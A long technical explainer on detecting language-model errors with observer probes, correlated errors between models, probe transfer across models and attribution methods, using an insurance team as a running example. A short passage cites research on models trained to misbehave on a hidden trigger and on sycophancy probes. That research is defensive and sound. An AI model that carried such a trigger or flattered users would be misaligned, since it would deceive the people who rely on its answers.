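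They also asked each observer directly whether any part of the answer was unsupported, and used its probability of answering "yes" as the score. AUROC was only 0.418 to 0.728. The probe had thousands of annotated examples and the observer had a single untuned prompt, so this result doesn't prove that hidden states contain much more information than an observer can express.

The next table breaks down the results for the largest observer, Qwen2.5-14B, by the model that wrote the answers.

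| Target | Share of answers with unsupported content | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.811 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.824 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.865 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.916 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.842 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.886 |
| All six together | 34.9% | 0.894 |

The combined AUROC is higher than the individual targets' average of 0.857. Mixing targets makes the task easier, because a probe can score higher by distinguishing the text of a model that makes few errors from that of a model that makes many. For example, a score that gave every Mistral answer the same risk and every GPT-4 answer the same lower risk would have an AUROC of 0.5 within each model, but about 0.76 on the two sets together. The single-target figures are the relevant ones for a team that uses one target at a time.

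The probe's training data included answers from all six targets. To test the probe on a new target, Rathmayr and colleagues refitted it without one model's answers and then used it to score that model's answers. In the strictest version, they also removed every test prompt from the training data, and AUROC fell by 0.003 on average. They estimate that a new target lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02. The six targets all date from 2023, so the result may not hold for current models.

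The cut-off transfers less well than the ranking. For example, a probe that flags 75% of unsupported answers and 15% of supported ones would raise about 360 flags among 1,000 answers if 350 were unsupported, and 73% of those flags would be right. If only 100 were unsupported, the same probe would raise 210 flags, and only 36% would be right. This is roughly what happened with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. At a cut-off of 0.5, the actual probe's F1 score (higher is better) was 0.763 overall and about 0.40 for each of those two models.

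### The target can change but the observer cannot

An observer probe works on text from new targets because its input always comes from the same observer. With a different observer, the probe's weights no longer refer to the same quantities. Rathmayr and colleagues expect a probe fitted on one observer to fail on another because the two observers' hidden states are not aligned, but they didn't test this.

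Even small changes to the observer can lower AUROC. During development, Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran observers at a different numerical precision from the one used for fitting, and AUROC dropped by 0.02 to 0.16. A team that compresses its observer should therefore treat it as a new observer. The layout of the passages, question and answer in the observer's input must also stay the same.

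Correctness models are also tied to their observers, because the training is stored in the observer's own weights or in LoRA weights made to fit them. Borrowed confidence needs no retraining when the second model is replaced, but the new model produces different probabilities, so any cut-off or mixing weight has to be rechecked.

A team that replaces its observer can keep the marked answers. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on Mistral-Small-24B twice, once with Mistral's own text and once with text from Llama-3.1-8B, and the AUROCs differed by no more than 0.02. Rathmayr and colleagues needed less than an hour on one A100 GPU to compute a new observer's hidden states for all their training answers. If the new observer is an unfamiliar type of model, the team also has to search for the best layer.

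The insurance team could therefore keep using one open-weight observer, with its precision and input layout fixed, through several changes of commercial model. At each change, staff would mark a sample of the new model's answers to reset the cut-off and check whether the observer's ranking still holds. This becomes less certain as the target models become larger than the observer. If the ranking has weakened, the team can use the marked answers to fit a probe on a larger observer.

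## Why can an outside model predict another model's errors?

The outside models in the previous section may succeed because the same questions are hard for most models. A second model could then predict the target's errors from the question alone. A model's hidden states may also contain information about whether its answer will be right that no other model's hidden states contain. An outside model can detect shared difficulty but not this private information, so the errors it misses depend partly on the balance between the two.

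### Two models that are each right 70% of the time

Suppose models A and B each answer 70% of a set of questions correctly, and their results overlap like this:

| | B is right | B is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A is right | 60% | 10% |
| A is wrong | 10% | 20% |

A team that knew B's results could predict that A gets the same questions right and wrong. That prediction would be correct for 80% of the questions, compared with 70% for always predicting "right". Scoring A's answers by whether B answered the same question correctly gives an AUROC of 0.76.

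If the models' errors were independent, they would agree on correctness less often:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

The error correlation measures this overlap on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. Here it is (0.20 − 0.09) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.52.

The prediction is always wrong on the 20% of questions where only one model is right, so its overall accuracy is 80%. A probe on A's own hidden states might be correct on half of those questions and on seven eighths of the rest, which also comes to 80%. The two methods would have the same overall accuracy, although only the probe has any information about where A differs from B.

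### How often models fail together

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, for 1,800 pairs.

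When two models were both wrong on a HELM question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

More accurate models made more similar errors in all three datasets, even after the researchers accounted for whether the models came from the same company. In their HELM regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. For two models one standard deviation above average, the figure is about 74%. Coming from the same company adds 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face, where sharing an architecture adds another 8.

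These figures describe which wrong answers two models choose when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong on the same question. Random choice is also too low a baseline, because some wrong options are likely choices for every model and some models favour particular answer letters. Ali (2026) studied 24 models in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* and found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors was a preference for certain answer letters. The preference stayed with the letters when the options were rotated, and the pattern depended on a single small model.

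Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question draws wrong answers to the same option. Pairs still failed together more than this baseline predicts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the remaining overlap averaged 0.167 for the fifth of pairs whose writing shared the most sequential patterns and 0.086 for the fifth that shared the fewest. The baseline accounts for tempting options but not for differences in difficulty between questions, so shared difficulty probably explains part of this overlap.

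*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) measured joint failure directly in current models. The study had models judge which of two replies was better and compared their choices with reference labels. The table gives results for 400 pairs of replies from RewardBench, a benchmark for such judgments.

| Judges compared | Average accuracy | Average error correlation |
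|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 |
| Five open-weight models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters | 66% | 0.20 |
| One of the six commercial models with one of the five open-weight models | 89% and 66% | 0.07 |

The models in the top row made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their error rate was about 8%, so when one of them was wrong, another was wrong about 60% of the time.

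A small open-weight model's mistakes, by contrast, are of little help in predicting a commercial model's. At these accuracies, a correlation of 0.07 means the commercial model is wrong on roughly 14% of the pairs the open-weight model gets wrong and 9% of the pairs it gets right. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the open-weight models found each pair, the average correlation among commercial models rose only from 0.465 to 0.467, so strong models seem to have difficulties in common that small models don't share.

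Judging replies is a different task from answering questions, and some of the shared errors may be faults in the reference labels. If a label is wrong, several good judges will all appear to make the same mistake.

Subject difficulty is more consistent across models. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared accuracy by subject across 12 model configurations. The other models' average accuracy correlated at 0.83 with that of the target, the model being predicted, and only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the target. But subject averages hide differences on individual questions, and a reliability estimate depends on those differences.

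### Looking for a private trace

Xiao and colleagues, who trained one judge on the answer records of eight models, argue that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. They also trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. When the judges could read the answers, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did, which the researchers attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subject.

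They then removed the answers so that a judge could not gain by knowing the solution. Accuracy was now 77.6% for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting that it would be right would have scored about as well. These results are therefore weak evidence for or against self-knowledge.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran a more sensitive test using AUROC. Their target models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They used three datasets for factual knowledge (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two for mathematics (MATH and GSM1K).

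Each probe was trained to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. For each target, one probe used the target's own hidden states, and others used the hidden states of the remaining two models and of a text-embedding model. All the probes used hidden states from the last token of the question, before any model had written an answer.

On the full datasets, a target's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage. Gemma's own probe did better than the outside probes on factual questions. But Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside source for the other two targets, so they seem to be more informative in general rather than especially informative about Gemma.

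The target and outside models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. As in the worked example, this much agreement could hide a private trace. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They did not refit the probes on these questions, because a refitted probe could score well just by learning to predict the opposite of the outside model's result.

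On these disagreement subsets, the target's own probe did better in all nine combinations of target and factual dataset. It closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1, which is a small difference in AUROC. When the researchers added the larger Qwen3-32B as another outside source, the gain for the three original targets was between 0.015 and 0.034, averaged over layers, and remained statistically significant in seven of the nine combinations. At the best layer, the gain was between 0.030 and 0.081.

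Ashuach and colleagues found no such advantage in mathematics. The probes performed about equally on MATH, and the outside probes often did better on GSM1K, although each GSM1K subset had only 142 to 216 questions. The researchers suggest that success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has memorized, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem lies in its structure, which any model can process. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits this explanation, but they did not intervene on the models to test the cause.

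Even a model's own hidden states barely predicted its success on factual questions where another model's result differed. The published differences and percentages imply that probes of the target models' own hidden states had AUROCs of roughly 0.74 to 0.80 on all factual questions, but only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these disagreement subsets.

The test may also exaggerate the advantage of using the target's own hidden states. If an outside model's hidden states contain information about its own success, that information helps predict the target's success on the full dataset, where the two models usually agree. On the disagreement subset, one model succeeds whenever the other fails, so the same information misleads the outside probe. Part of the gap may therefore come from this misleading information rather than from extra information in the target's hidden states.

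These probes could not detect a signal that forms only after the model has answered, such as the one reported in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026). In that paper, probes on hidden states predict a model's verdict when it checks an answer better than its stated confidence and log-probabilities do. The direction these probes use is almost perpendicular to the one that predicts whether the model can answer the question, and the paper presents this as evidence that the signal is more than question difficulty. However, unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular in spaces with thousands of dimensions. The comparison is also within one model, so it doesn't show that the signal is private.

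### Explanations and self-predictions

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found evidence of self-knowledge in models' explanations. They gave a model a case, such as a patient's details, and asked for a verdict and an explanation. Other models then predicted its verdict on a similar case, with and without seeing the explanation.

The leading models' own explanations removed a net 30% to 36% of the prediction errors across five families. Explanations by models from other families that had reached the same verdict removed 28% to 33%, about nine tenths as much. The models' own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which was statistically significant in every family.

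This doesn't conflict with Xiao and colleagues' claim, because the two studies concern different predictions. An explanation showing that a model gives great weight to a patient's age can help predict the model's next verdict, but it doesn't show whether that verdict or the one being explained is correct.

Self-knowledge also seems to depend on what the model has to report. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their own rates of behaviour on nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Even when the models could read the exact test items, the average correlation between predicted and actual rates was only 0.24. Other models' predictions about themselves correlated better with the target's behaviour, at 0.35. Explaining a verdict on a particular case may draw on information that a general forecast does not.

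### Which errors an outside model misses

These results suggest that signals transferred between models mostly detect questions that are hard for both models, and so are weakest on errors peculiar to the target. This is an inference from separate studies that no single experiment has established. The most direct support comes from Ashuach and colleagues, whose outside probes matched the targets' own probes on full datasets but performed close to chance on factual questions where the models differed. Hossain and colleagues found a low correlation between small open-weight models and commercial ones, which suggests that difficulty is only partly shared when models differ greatly in ability.

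The inference applies most clearly to methods that use only the question. An outside model that also reads the target's answer can catch an error that only the target makes if it gets the question right. In the worked example, suppose B answers every question and flags A's answer whenever the two differ. Out of 100 questions, B catches the 10 errors that only A makes. Both models are wrong on another 20. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of these, as the average pair did on HELM, B flags 8 and misses 12. B also wrongly flags A's answers to the 10 questions that only A gets right.

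B therefore catches 18 of A's 30 errors, and 18 of its 28 flags are correct. It misses only errors that it also makes. Predicting A's errors from B's own success instead catches all 20 errors that both models make but misses the 10 that only A makes.

To find out which weakness its observer has, the insurance team can have the observer answer the same questions that staff used to check the commercial model. The team can then count how many of the commercial model's errors the observer's score catches, separately for questions the observer got right and questions it got wrong. If the score mostly catches errors on questions the observer also got wrong, it is mainly detecting hard questions. In that case, the team should keep sampling the commercial model several times per question, because disagreement among those samples comes from the commercial model itself and may reveal errors the observer's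 score misses.

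## Why does a probe on one model's hidden states fail on another's?

A probe multiplies each entry of a hidden state by a learned weight, so it works only if each entry keeps its meaning. In two separately trained models, the 300th entries of the hidden states share only their position. Observer probes avoid this problem because the same observer model processes every target's text. A probe trained on one target's own hidden states usually performs at chance on another target's. The main exceptions are models trained from the same base.

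### A turn that changes the score but not the answer

Suppose a model's hidden states have two entries, and the state for some answer is (2, 1). A probe with weights (1, 0) gives a score of 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2, and a positive score means the answer is probably right. The model's next layer has weights (3, 1), so its output is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7.

Rotating the whole space by 90 degrees moves each point (x, y) to (−y, x), so the state becomes (−1, 2). If the next layer's weights rotate too, from (3, 1) to (−1, 3), the output is still (−1) × (−1) + 3 × 2 = 7, and the model writes the same answer. But the old probe now gives −1, which wrongly indicates an error. A probe rotated with the space has weights (0, 1) and gives 2 again.

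After the turn, the old probe's score depends only on what used to be the second entry. If that entry recorded whether the question mentions a date, the probe would now rank answers by that. This is why a probe moved to another model tends to perform near chance instead of being reliably wrong. The effect is stronger in real models. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 1 ÷ √4096, or 0.016, so the old weights would detect almost none of the new model's signal.

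The information itself is still there. If a rotation Q turns every state h into Qh, a probe with weights Qw gives exactly the old scores:

(Qw) · (Qh) = w · h.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) considers a broader class of changes, affine maps, which combine a linear map with a shift. Linear probes remain linear under these maps, so a team can repeat the fitting procedure on a new model, although it cannot reuse the old probe's weights.

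### Which changes are exact in a real transformer

Transformers rescale their hidden states between layers, and the type of rescaling determines which changes to those states leave the output exactly the same. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides a state by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so rotating before or after this division gives the same result. *ARO* (2026) uses this fact to show that applying the same rotation to every matrix that takes input from the residual stream or adds output to it leaves the model's function unchanged.

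RMSNorm also multiplies each entry by its own learned scale, which would interfere with a rotation. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), merging these scales into the next layer's weights beforehand makes the rotation exact.

Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the entries before rescaling them. Flipping the sign of one entry changes that average, for example from 1.5 for (2, 1) to 0.5 for (2, −1). *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that reordering the entries is exact with both LayerNorm and RMSNorm, but flipping individual signs is exact only with RMSNorm. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites LayerNorm as RMSNorm with extra linear steps, which makes any rotation exact for LayerNorm models too.

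| Change | Does the model's output stay the same? |
|---|---|
| Reorder the neurons inside one feed-forward block | Yes, and the hidden states don't change either |
| Reorder the entries of the hidden state | Yes |
| Flip the signs of some entries | Yes with RMSNorm, no with LayerNorm |
| Rotate the whole space | Yes, after merging the scales (RMSNorm) or rewriting the model (LayerNorm) |
| Stretch one axis | Only approximately, because this changes the lengths of states unevenly |

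All but the first of these changes require matching changes throughout the model. By contrast, *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) notes that engineers can reorder the neurons in each feed-forward block independently. This reordering doesn't affect a probe on hidden states, but it would break one fitted to individual neurons.

Because of these symmetries, a model's behaviour does not determine the axes of its hidden states. Two separately trained models differ by more than a rotation because they also learn different things, so any map between their hidden states is only approximate.

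### Detectors moved directly to another model

*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested direct reuse in a pilot with Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-8B. The three models have hidden states of the same size, so a probe fitted on one can run on the others without conversion. The pilot used up to 1,000 examples from each of seven benchmarks, covering factual questions, conversation, mathematics, coding and tool use, with 20% of the examples used for training.

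Three detectors of wrong answers, MM, SEP and SAPLMA, each worked well on the model it was trained on but fell close to chance on the other two. MM uses the direction between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers, SEP is a probe trained to predict semantic entropy, and SAPLMA is a small neural network trained on right and wrong examples. In a related test on five pairs of models, a small neural network trained on one model's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.52 on the other's.

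The main experiment used eight models from three families. For each target model, Deng and colleagues trained detectors only on models from the other two families. The table gives the average AUROC over the seven benchmarks for the best of four existing detectors, the training-free InterrogateLLM, and CHORD, the researchers' own method.

| Target | Best existing trained detector | InterrogateLLM | CHORD |
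|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.521 | 0.707 | 0.794 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.521 | 0.716 | 0.806 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 0.523 | 0.737 | 0.830 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.511 | 0.709 | 0.803 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.521 | 0.715 | 0.808 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.522 | 0.717 | 0.809 |
| Ministral3-8B | 0.518 | 0.709 | 0.788 |
| Ministral3-14B | 0.509 | 0.711 | 0.796 |

When Deng and colleagues kept the model and changed the benchmark instead, the four existing detectors averaged 0.637 to 0.680. This suggests that the detectors had learned something useful about errors but could apply it only in the original model's hidden-state space. The researchers caution that the two experiments used different training data, so the comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

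The best layer for a probe also varies between models. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found it at layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, 16 in Mistral-7B and 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. Always using the middle layer lowered the average AUROC only slightly, from 0.952 with the best layer to 0.941. Still, a team that refits a probe should choose the layer again.

### Comparing states with each other

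CHORD tries to avoid the problem by using relations between hidden states within one model. In the two-dimensional example, the states (2, 1) and (0, 1) are 2 apart. After the 90-degree turn, they are at (−1, 2) and (−1, 0), and still 2 apart. Angles between states don't change either.

CHORD selects several layers and tokens from each answer and cuts each hidden state into blocks, which become the nodes of a graph. For each pair of nodes, it records how far apart they are in layer, token and block position, along with the distance and cosine similarity between their vectors. A neural network combines all this into a probability that the answer is truthful. To make states from different models equally long, CHORD spreads the entries of shorter ones over a longer vector and fills the gaps with zeros.

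CHORD's training also prepares the detector for new models. Each step holds out one source model and favours changes that improve results on it. Replacing this with ordinary training lowered CHORD's average AUROC from 0.804 to 0.727, and removing the part of the network that uses relations lowered it to 0.708. InterrogateLLM averaged 0.715, so CHORD needs both this training procedure and the relational part of the network to have a clear lead.

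The coordinate argument doesn't fully explain this success. Each node also contains the raw entries of its block, which would change if the space were rotated. So would a simpler set of features that Deng and colleagues built by hand, which are distance-weighted averages of hidden states. Yet detectors trained on these features reached 0.62 to 0.73 on new models in most versions. Either the models' axes have more in common than the pilot suggests, or the features pick up something cruder, such as the overall size of the states. Deng and colleagues didn't test either possibility directly.

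CHORD requires full access to the new model's internals and marked answers from several source models. It also counts "I don't know" as truthful, so part of its AUROC may come from recognizing refusals. Its lead was smallest on coding problems, where it scored 0.734 and InterrogateLLM 0.694. The reported results measure how well CHORD ranks answers and don't show whether a cut-off would carry over to a new model.

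### Detectors that use attention

Attention weights measure how much each token draws on every earlier one. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change them, but a detector based on them can still fail on another model because each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights, and their order is arbitrary. If a detector learns a coefficient for the fifth head in layer 12, there is no reason to expect that coefficient to work for the fifth head in layer 12 of another model.

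Deng and colleagues tested four existing detectors, including LapEigvals, which uses features of attention maps. LapEigvals had an average AUROC of 0.498 on new model families. The order of the attention heads may be the cause, though the study doesn't isolate its effect. One detector's failure also doesn't rule out transfer for others.

A measure that averages over heads avoids the ordering problem. Aiersilan computed the entropy of the last token's attention in the first layer, which is high when attention is spread across many tokens. On questions that came with a supporting passage, high entropy indicated a wrong answer in all three models, with AUROCs of 0.941 for Llama, 0.902 for Mistral and 0.866 for Qwen. The method required no fitting to the hidden states, but it was much weaker without a passage, with AUROCs of 0.489 to 0.774 even with the best of three layers.

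### Translating one space into another

If two models represent much the same information, a learned map can translate between their hidden states. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained affine maps between smaller and larger models within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families.

A map from one model's hidden states to another's is trained on the states that both models compute for the same text. Unlabeled web text is enough. Training adjusts the map until each token's translated state is close to the other model's actual state. It also fits a map in the opposite direction and penalizes the pair when translating a state to the other model and back doesn't recover the original. For two models with 4,096 entries per state, each map has about 16.8 million weights, compared with about 4,000 for a linear probe.

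Once the map exists, moving a probe is simple. If a state h from the new model translates to Ph + b in the old model's space, the old probe's score is

w · (Ph + b) = (Pᵀw) · h + w · b.

The right-hand side is a linear probe with weights Pᵀw on the new model. In the two-dimensional example, P turns (−1, 2) back into (2, 1), so the old probe gives 2 again.

Chen and colleagues moved probes from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M this way. The moved probes were about as accurate, averaged over eight classification tasks, as probes trained directly on the larger model. The tasks didn't include predicting whether a model's own answer is right, so it is unclear whether a correctness probe would be as accurate after being moved.

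Steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour, transferred with mixed results. Vectors that set the language of a model's replies worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others when moved between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They worked better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

The researchers also moved sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a few features from a large dictionary. When moved between the two Gemma models, they left 21% to 42% of the variation in hidden states unexplained. They were more useful as a starting point for training, since in the Pythia pair, continuing to train a moved autoencoder took 30% to 50% less computation than training one from scratch to the same high quality.

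Translation loses information, especially from a small model to a large one. Gemma-2-9B's later layers had a next-token loss of 3.28 when they ran on states translated from the 2B model, compared with 2.36 for the 9B model alone and 2.52 for the 2B model alone (lower is better). Chen and colleagues tested only pairs with the same tokenizer, so that tokens matched one to one, and did not try to translate between families.

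For a single correctness probe, refitting is usually simpler, because a team can reuse its old marked answers, as it can with a new observer. Translation makes more sense for sparse autoencoders, which take far more compute to train.

### Fine-tuned and instruction-tuned versions

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the two models' hidden states initially use the same directions. Training may then rotate some of these directions, but a moderate rotation lowers a probe's score only slightly. For example, a 30-degree rotation moves the hidden state (2, 0) to (1.73, 1), and the score from the probe (1, 0) falls from 2 to 1.73, which is 87% of its original value.

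Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured this in four model families, using probes that detect harmful requests. Tsatsos trained each probe on a base model and applied it unchanged to two successors, the developer's instruction-tuned version and a distilled version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning text written by a stronger model. The table gives AUROC, with the angle between the base's and the successor's safe-to-unsafe directions in brackets.

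| Base model | On the base model | On the distilled version | On the instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 (34.9°) | 0.872 (33.6°) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 (35.1°) | 0.925 (24.2°) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 (31.2°) | 0.926 (17.4°) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 (30.5°) | 0.938 (17.1°) |

The probes kept their ranking despite the rotation. On the distilled models, they achieved 88% to 98% of a newly fitted probe's separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

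The cut-off did less well. On a separate set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. A team that reuses a probe after fine-tuning therefore still has to check the cut-off.

Probes for truth also carry over to instruction-tuned versions, at least for simple statements. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) took probes fitted on the base version of Mistral-7B and applied them to its instruction-tuned version. They were 89% to 99% accurate on statements about cities, translations, inventors and animals. They were at most 0.2 percentage points less accurate than probes fitted on the tuned model, and on translations they were 4.7 points more accurate. However, judging a supplied statement is easier than judging an answer the model has just written.

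Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that a direction for stated confidence also survives instruction tuning. They took steering vectors from three base models and added them to the instruction-tuned versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, average stated confidence was 88% without steering, 11% with the strongest negative steering and 96% with the strongest positive steering. In the base model they examined most closely, this direction was almost perpendicular to the one that predicts correctness, so the result doesn't show that a correctness probe would survive too.

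Whether a probe transfers between models seems to depend more on a shared base model than on shared behaviour. Tsatsos cites work at Anthropic on models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Directions that detected the trigger transferred between models with the same base, even when their hidden goals differed, but not between models with different bases.

Some signals change even between models in the same family. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes generalize better between ordinary falsehoods and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in base models than in chat models. A truth probe that detects sycophantic answers in a base model may therefore miss them in its chat version. Refitting the probe doesn't always restore its performance. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), fine-tuning that changed only a small number of weights had inconsistent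 effects on probes for wrong answers and sometimes made them worse.

### Quantized versions

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which rounds them but isn't designed to rotate the hidden-state space, so a probe should transfer better to a quantized copy of its model than to a model from another family. Aiersilan found that 4-bit models still contain a strong signal, with linear probes reaching AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 on three of them. But Aiersilan fitted and tested each probe on the same 4-bit model, so these results don't show whether a probe fitted on the full-precision version would work on the 4-bit one.

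The accidental precision mismatch that Rathmayr and colleagues reported is closer to a test of whether a probe can be reused. It lowered AUROC by up to 0.16, which is much less than the drop between model families but could still make a good detector useless, so a team that quantizes its model should refit the probe.

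## Why must attributions be recomputed for each model?

A team that changes models should recompute its attributions, although it can sometimes keep a probe, at least when both models come from the same base. Most attribution methods describe the function a model computes, and two models can give the same answers while computing different functions. Some methods also depend on how engineers arranged the computation, so they can give different results for two programs with identical outputs. Attributions to components refer to parts, such as a particular attention head, that have no counterpart in another model.

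### Same answers, different functions

Suppose the insurance team's prompts state every exclusion twice, once in the policy and once in a summary. Let x1 be 1 if the policy excludes flood damage and 0 if it doesn't, and let x2 be the same for the summary. The old model computes f and the new one computes g, and in both cases the output is the log-odds that a flood claim is not covered:

f(x1, x2) = 2x1

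g(x1, x2) = x1 + x2.

The summary always matches the policy, so x1 equals x2 in every prompt. Both models output 2 when the exclusion is present and 0 when it is absent. Comparing their outputs on these prompts therefore can't reveal that the old model uses only the policy, while the new one gives equal weight to the policy and the summary.

Attributions reveal the difference. The gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input, is (2, 0) for f and (1, 1) for g. Leave-one-out gives the same numbers. Starting from (1, 1), removing x1 lowers f by 2 and removing x2 doesn't change it, while removing either input lowers g by 1. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, which are more elaborate, also give the same results. If the team reused the old attribution, it would wrongly conclude that the summary had no effect on the new model's answer.

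The models' agreement on the original prompts can't rule this out, because leave-one-out also depends on prompts with something removed. The team's data never include (1, 0), where f is 2 and g is 1. If the models also gave the same log-odds on all the altered prompts, their leave-one-out attributions would be identical. But checking that would require running the new model on every altered prompt, which is all the work leave-one-out requires. Black-box attributions therefore need recomputing too, even though they don't use a model's internals.

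### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

An input can affect the output even when its gradient is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

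Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of information, to the actual input x. The attribution for input i is

(x(i) − x′(i)) × average of ∂F/∂x(i) between x′ and x.

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

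A language model's inputs are tokens, so engineers apply the method to embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the model's first layer. They move from the baseline to the real embeddings in small equal steps, compute the gradient at each step, and multiply the average gradient by the distance moved. They then add up the resulting entries for each token. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all zeros.

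The attributions should add up to F(x) − F(x′), so engineers can check the sum to see whether they used enough steps. Sundararajan and colleagues usually came within 5% of the exact values with 20 to 300 steps, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. A step count that is enough for one model may therefore be too low for another.

Shapley values don't require gradients. The team starts with every piece of the prompt missing, restores the pieces one at a time in some order, and records how much each one changes the output. A piece's Shapley value is its average change over all n! orders of the n pieces:

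φ(i) = (1 ÷ n!) × Σ [F(earlier pieces and i) − F(earlier pieces)].

An exact calculation needs the output for every combination of pieces, which means 32 runs for five pieces and more than a million for 20. Researchers usually sample some of the orders instead. Each order takes about one run per piece, which still adds up to many runs when every token is a separate piece. *AtMan* (2023) estimates that SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, takes several hundred thousand forward passes, too many to be practical for large language models.

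Attributions can also differ between methods on the same model. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two methods on the function min(x1, x2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x1, because x1 is the smaller number all along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input 0.5. Leave-one-out would give each input 1, since removing either one reduces the output to 0. A team comparing two models therefore has to use the same method and baseline for both and split the prompt the same way, or it may mistake a difference between methods for a difference between models.

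### When the arrangement of the computation matters

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution methods should satisfy implementation invariance, which means giving identical results for two networks whose outputs are equal on all inputs. Leave-one-out and Shapley values satisfy it because they use only outputs, and integrated gradients satisfies it because a function's gradient doesn't depend on how the function is computed. The requirement doesn't apply to f and g, because their outputs differ at (1, 0).

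The guarantee for integrated gradients is limited for language models because the path from the baseline passes through embeddings that don't correspond to any text. Two models could give the same output for every possible prompt but respond differently to those embeddings, and so receive different attributions.

Attention rollout and relevance propagation do not satisfy the requirement. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, designed rollout to estimate how much of each input token reaches the final hidden state. For each layer, they average the attention weights over all heads to get a matrix W. They then mix W equally with the identity matrix I, which represents the part of the hidden state that the layer passes on unchanged:

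A = 0.5W + 0.5I.

Multiplying these matrices, from the last layer L down to the first, gives the rollout:

R = A(L) × … × A(2) × A(1).

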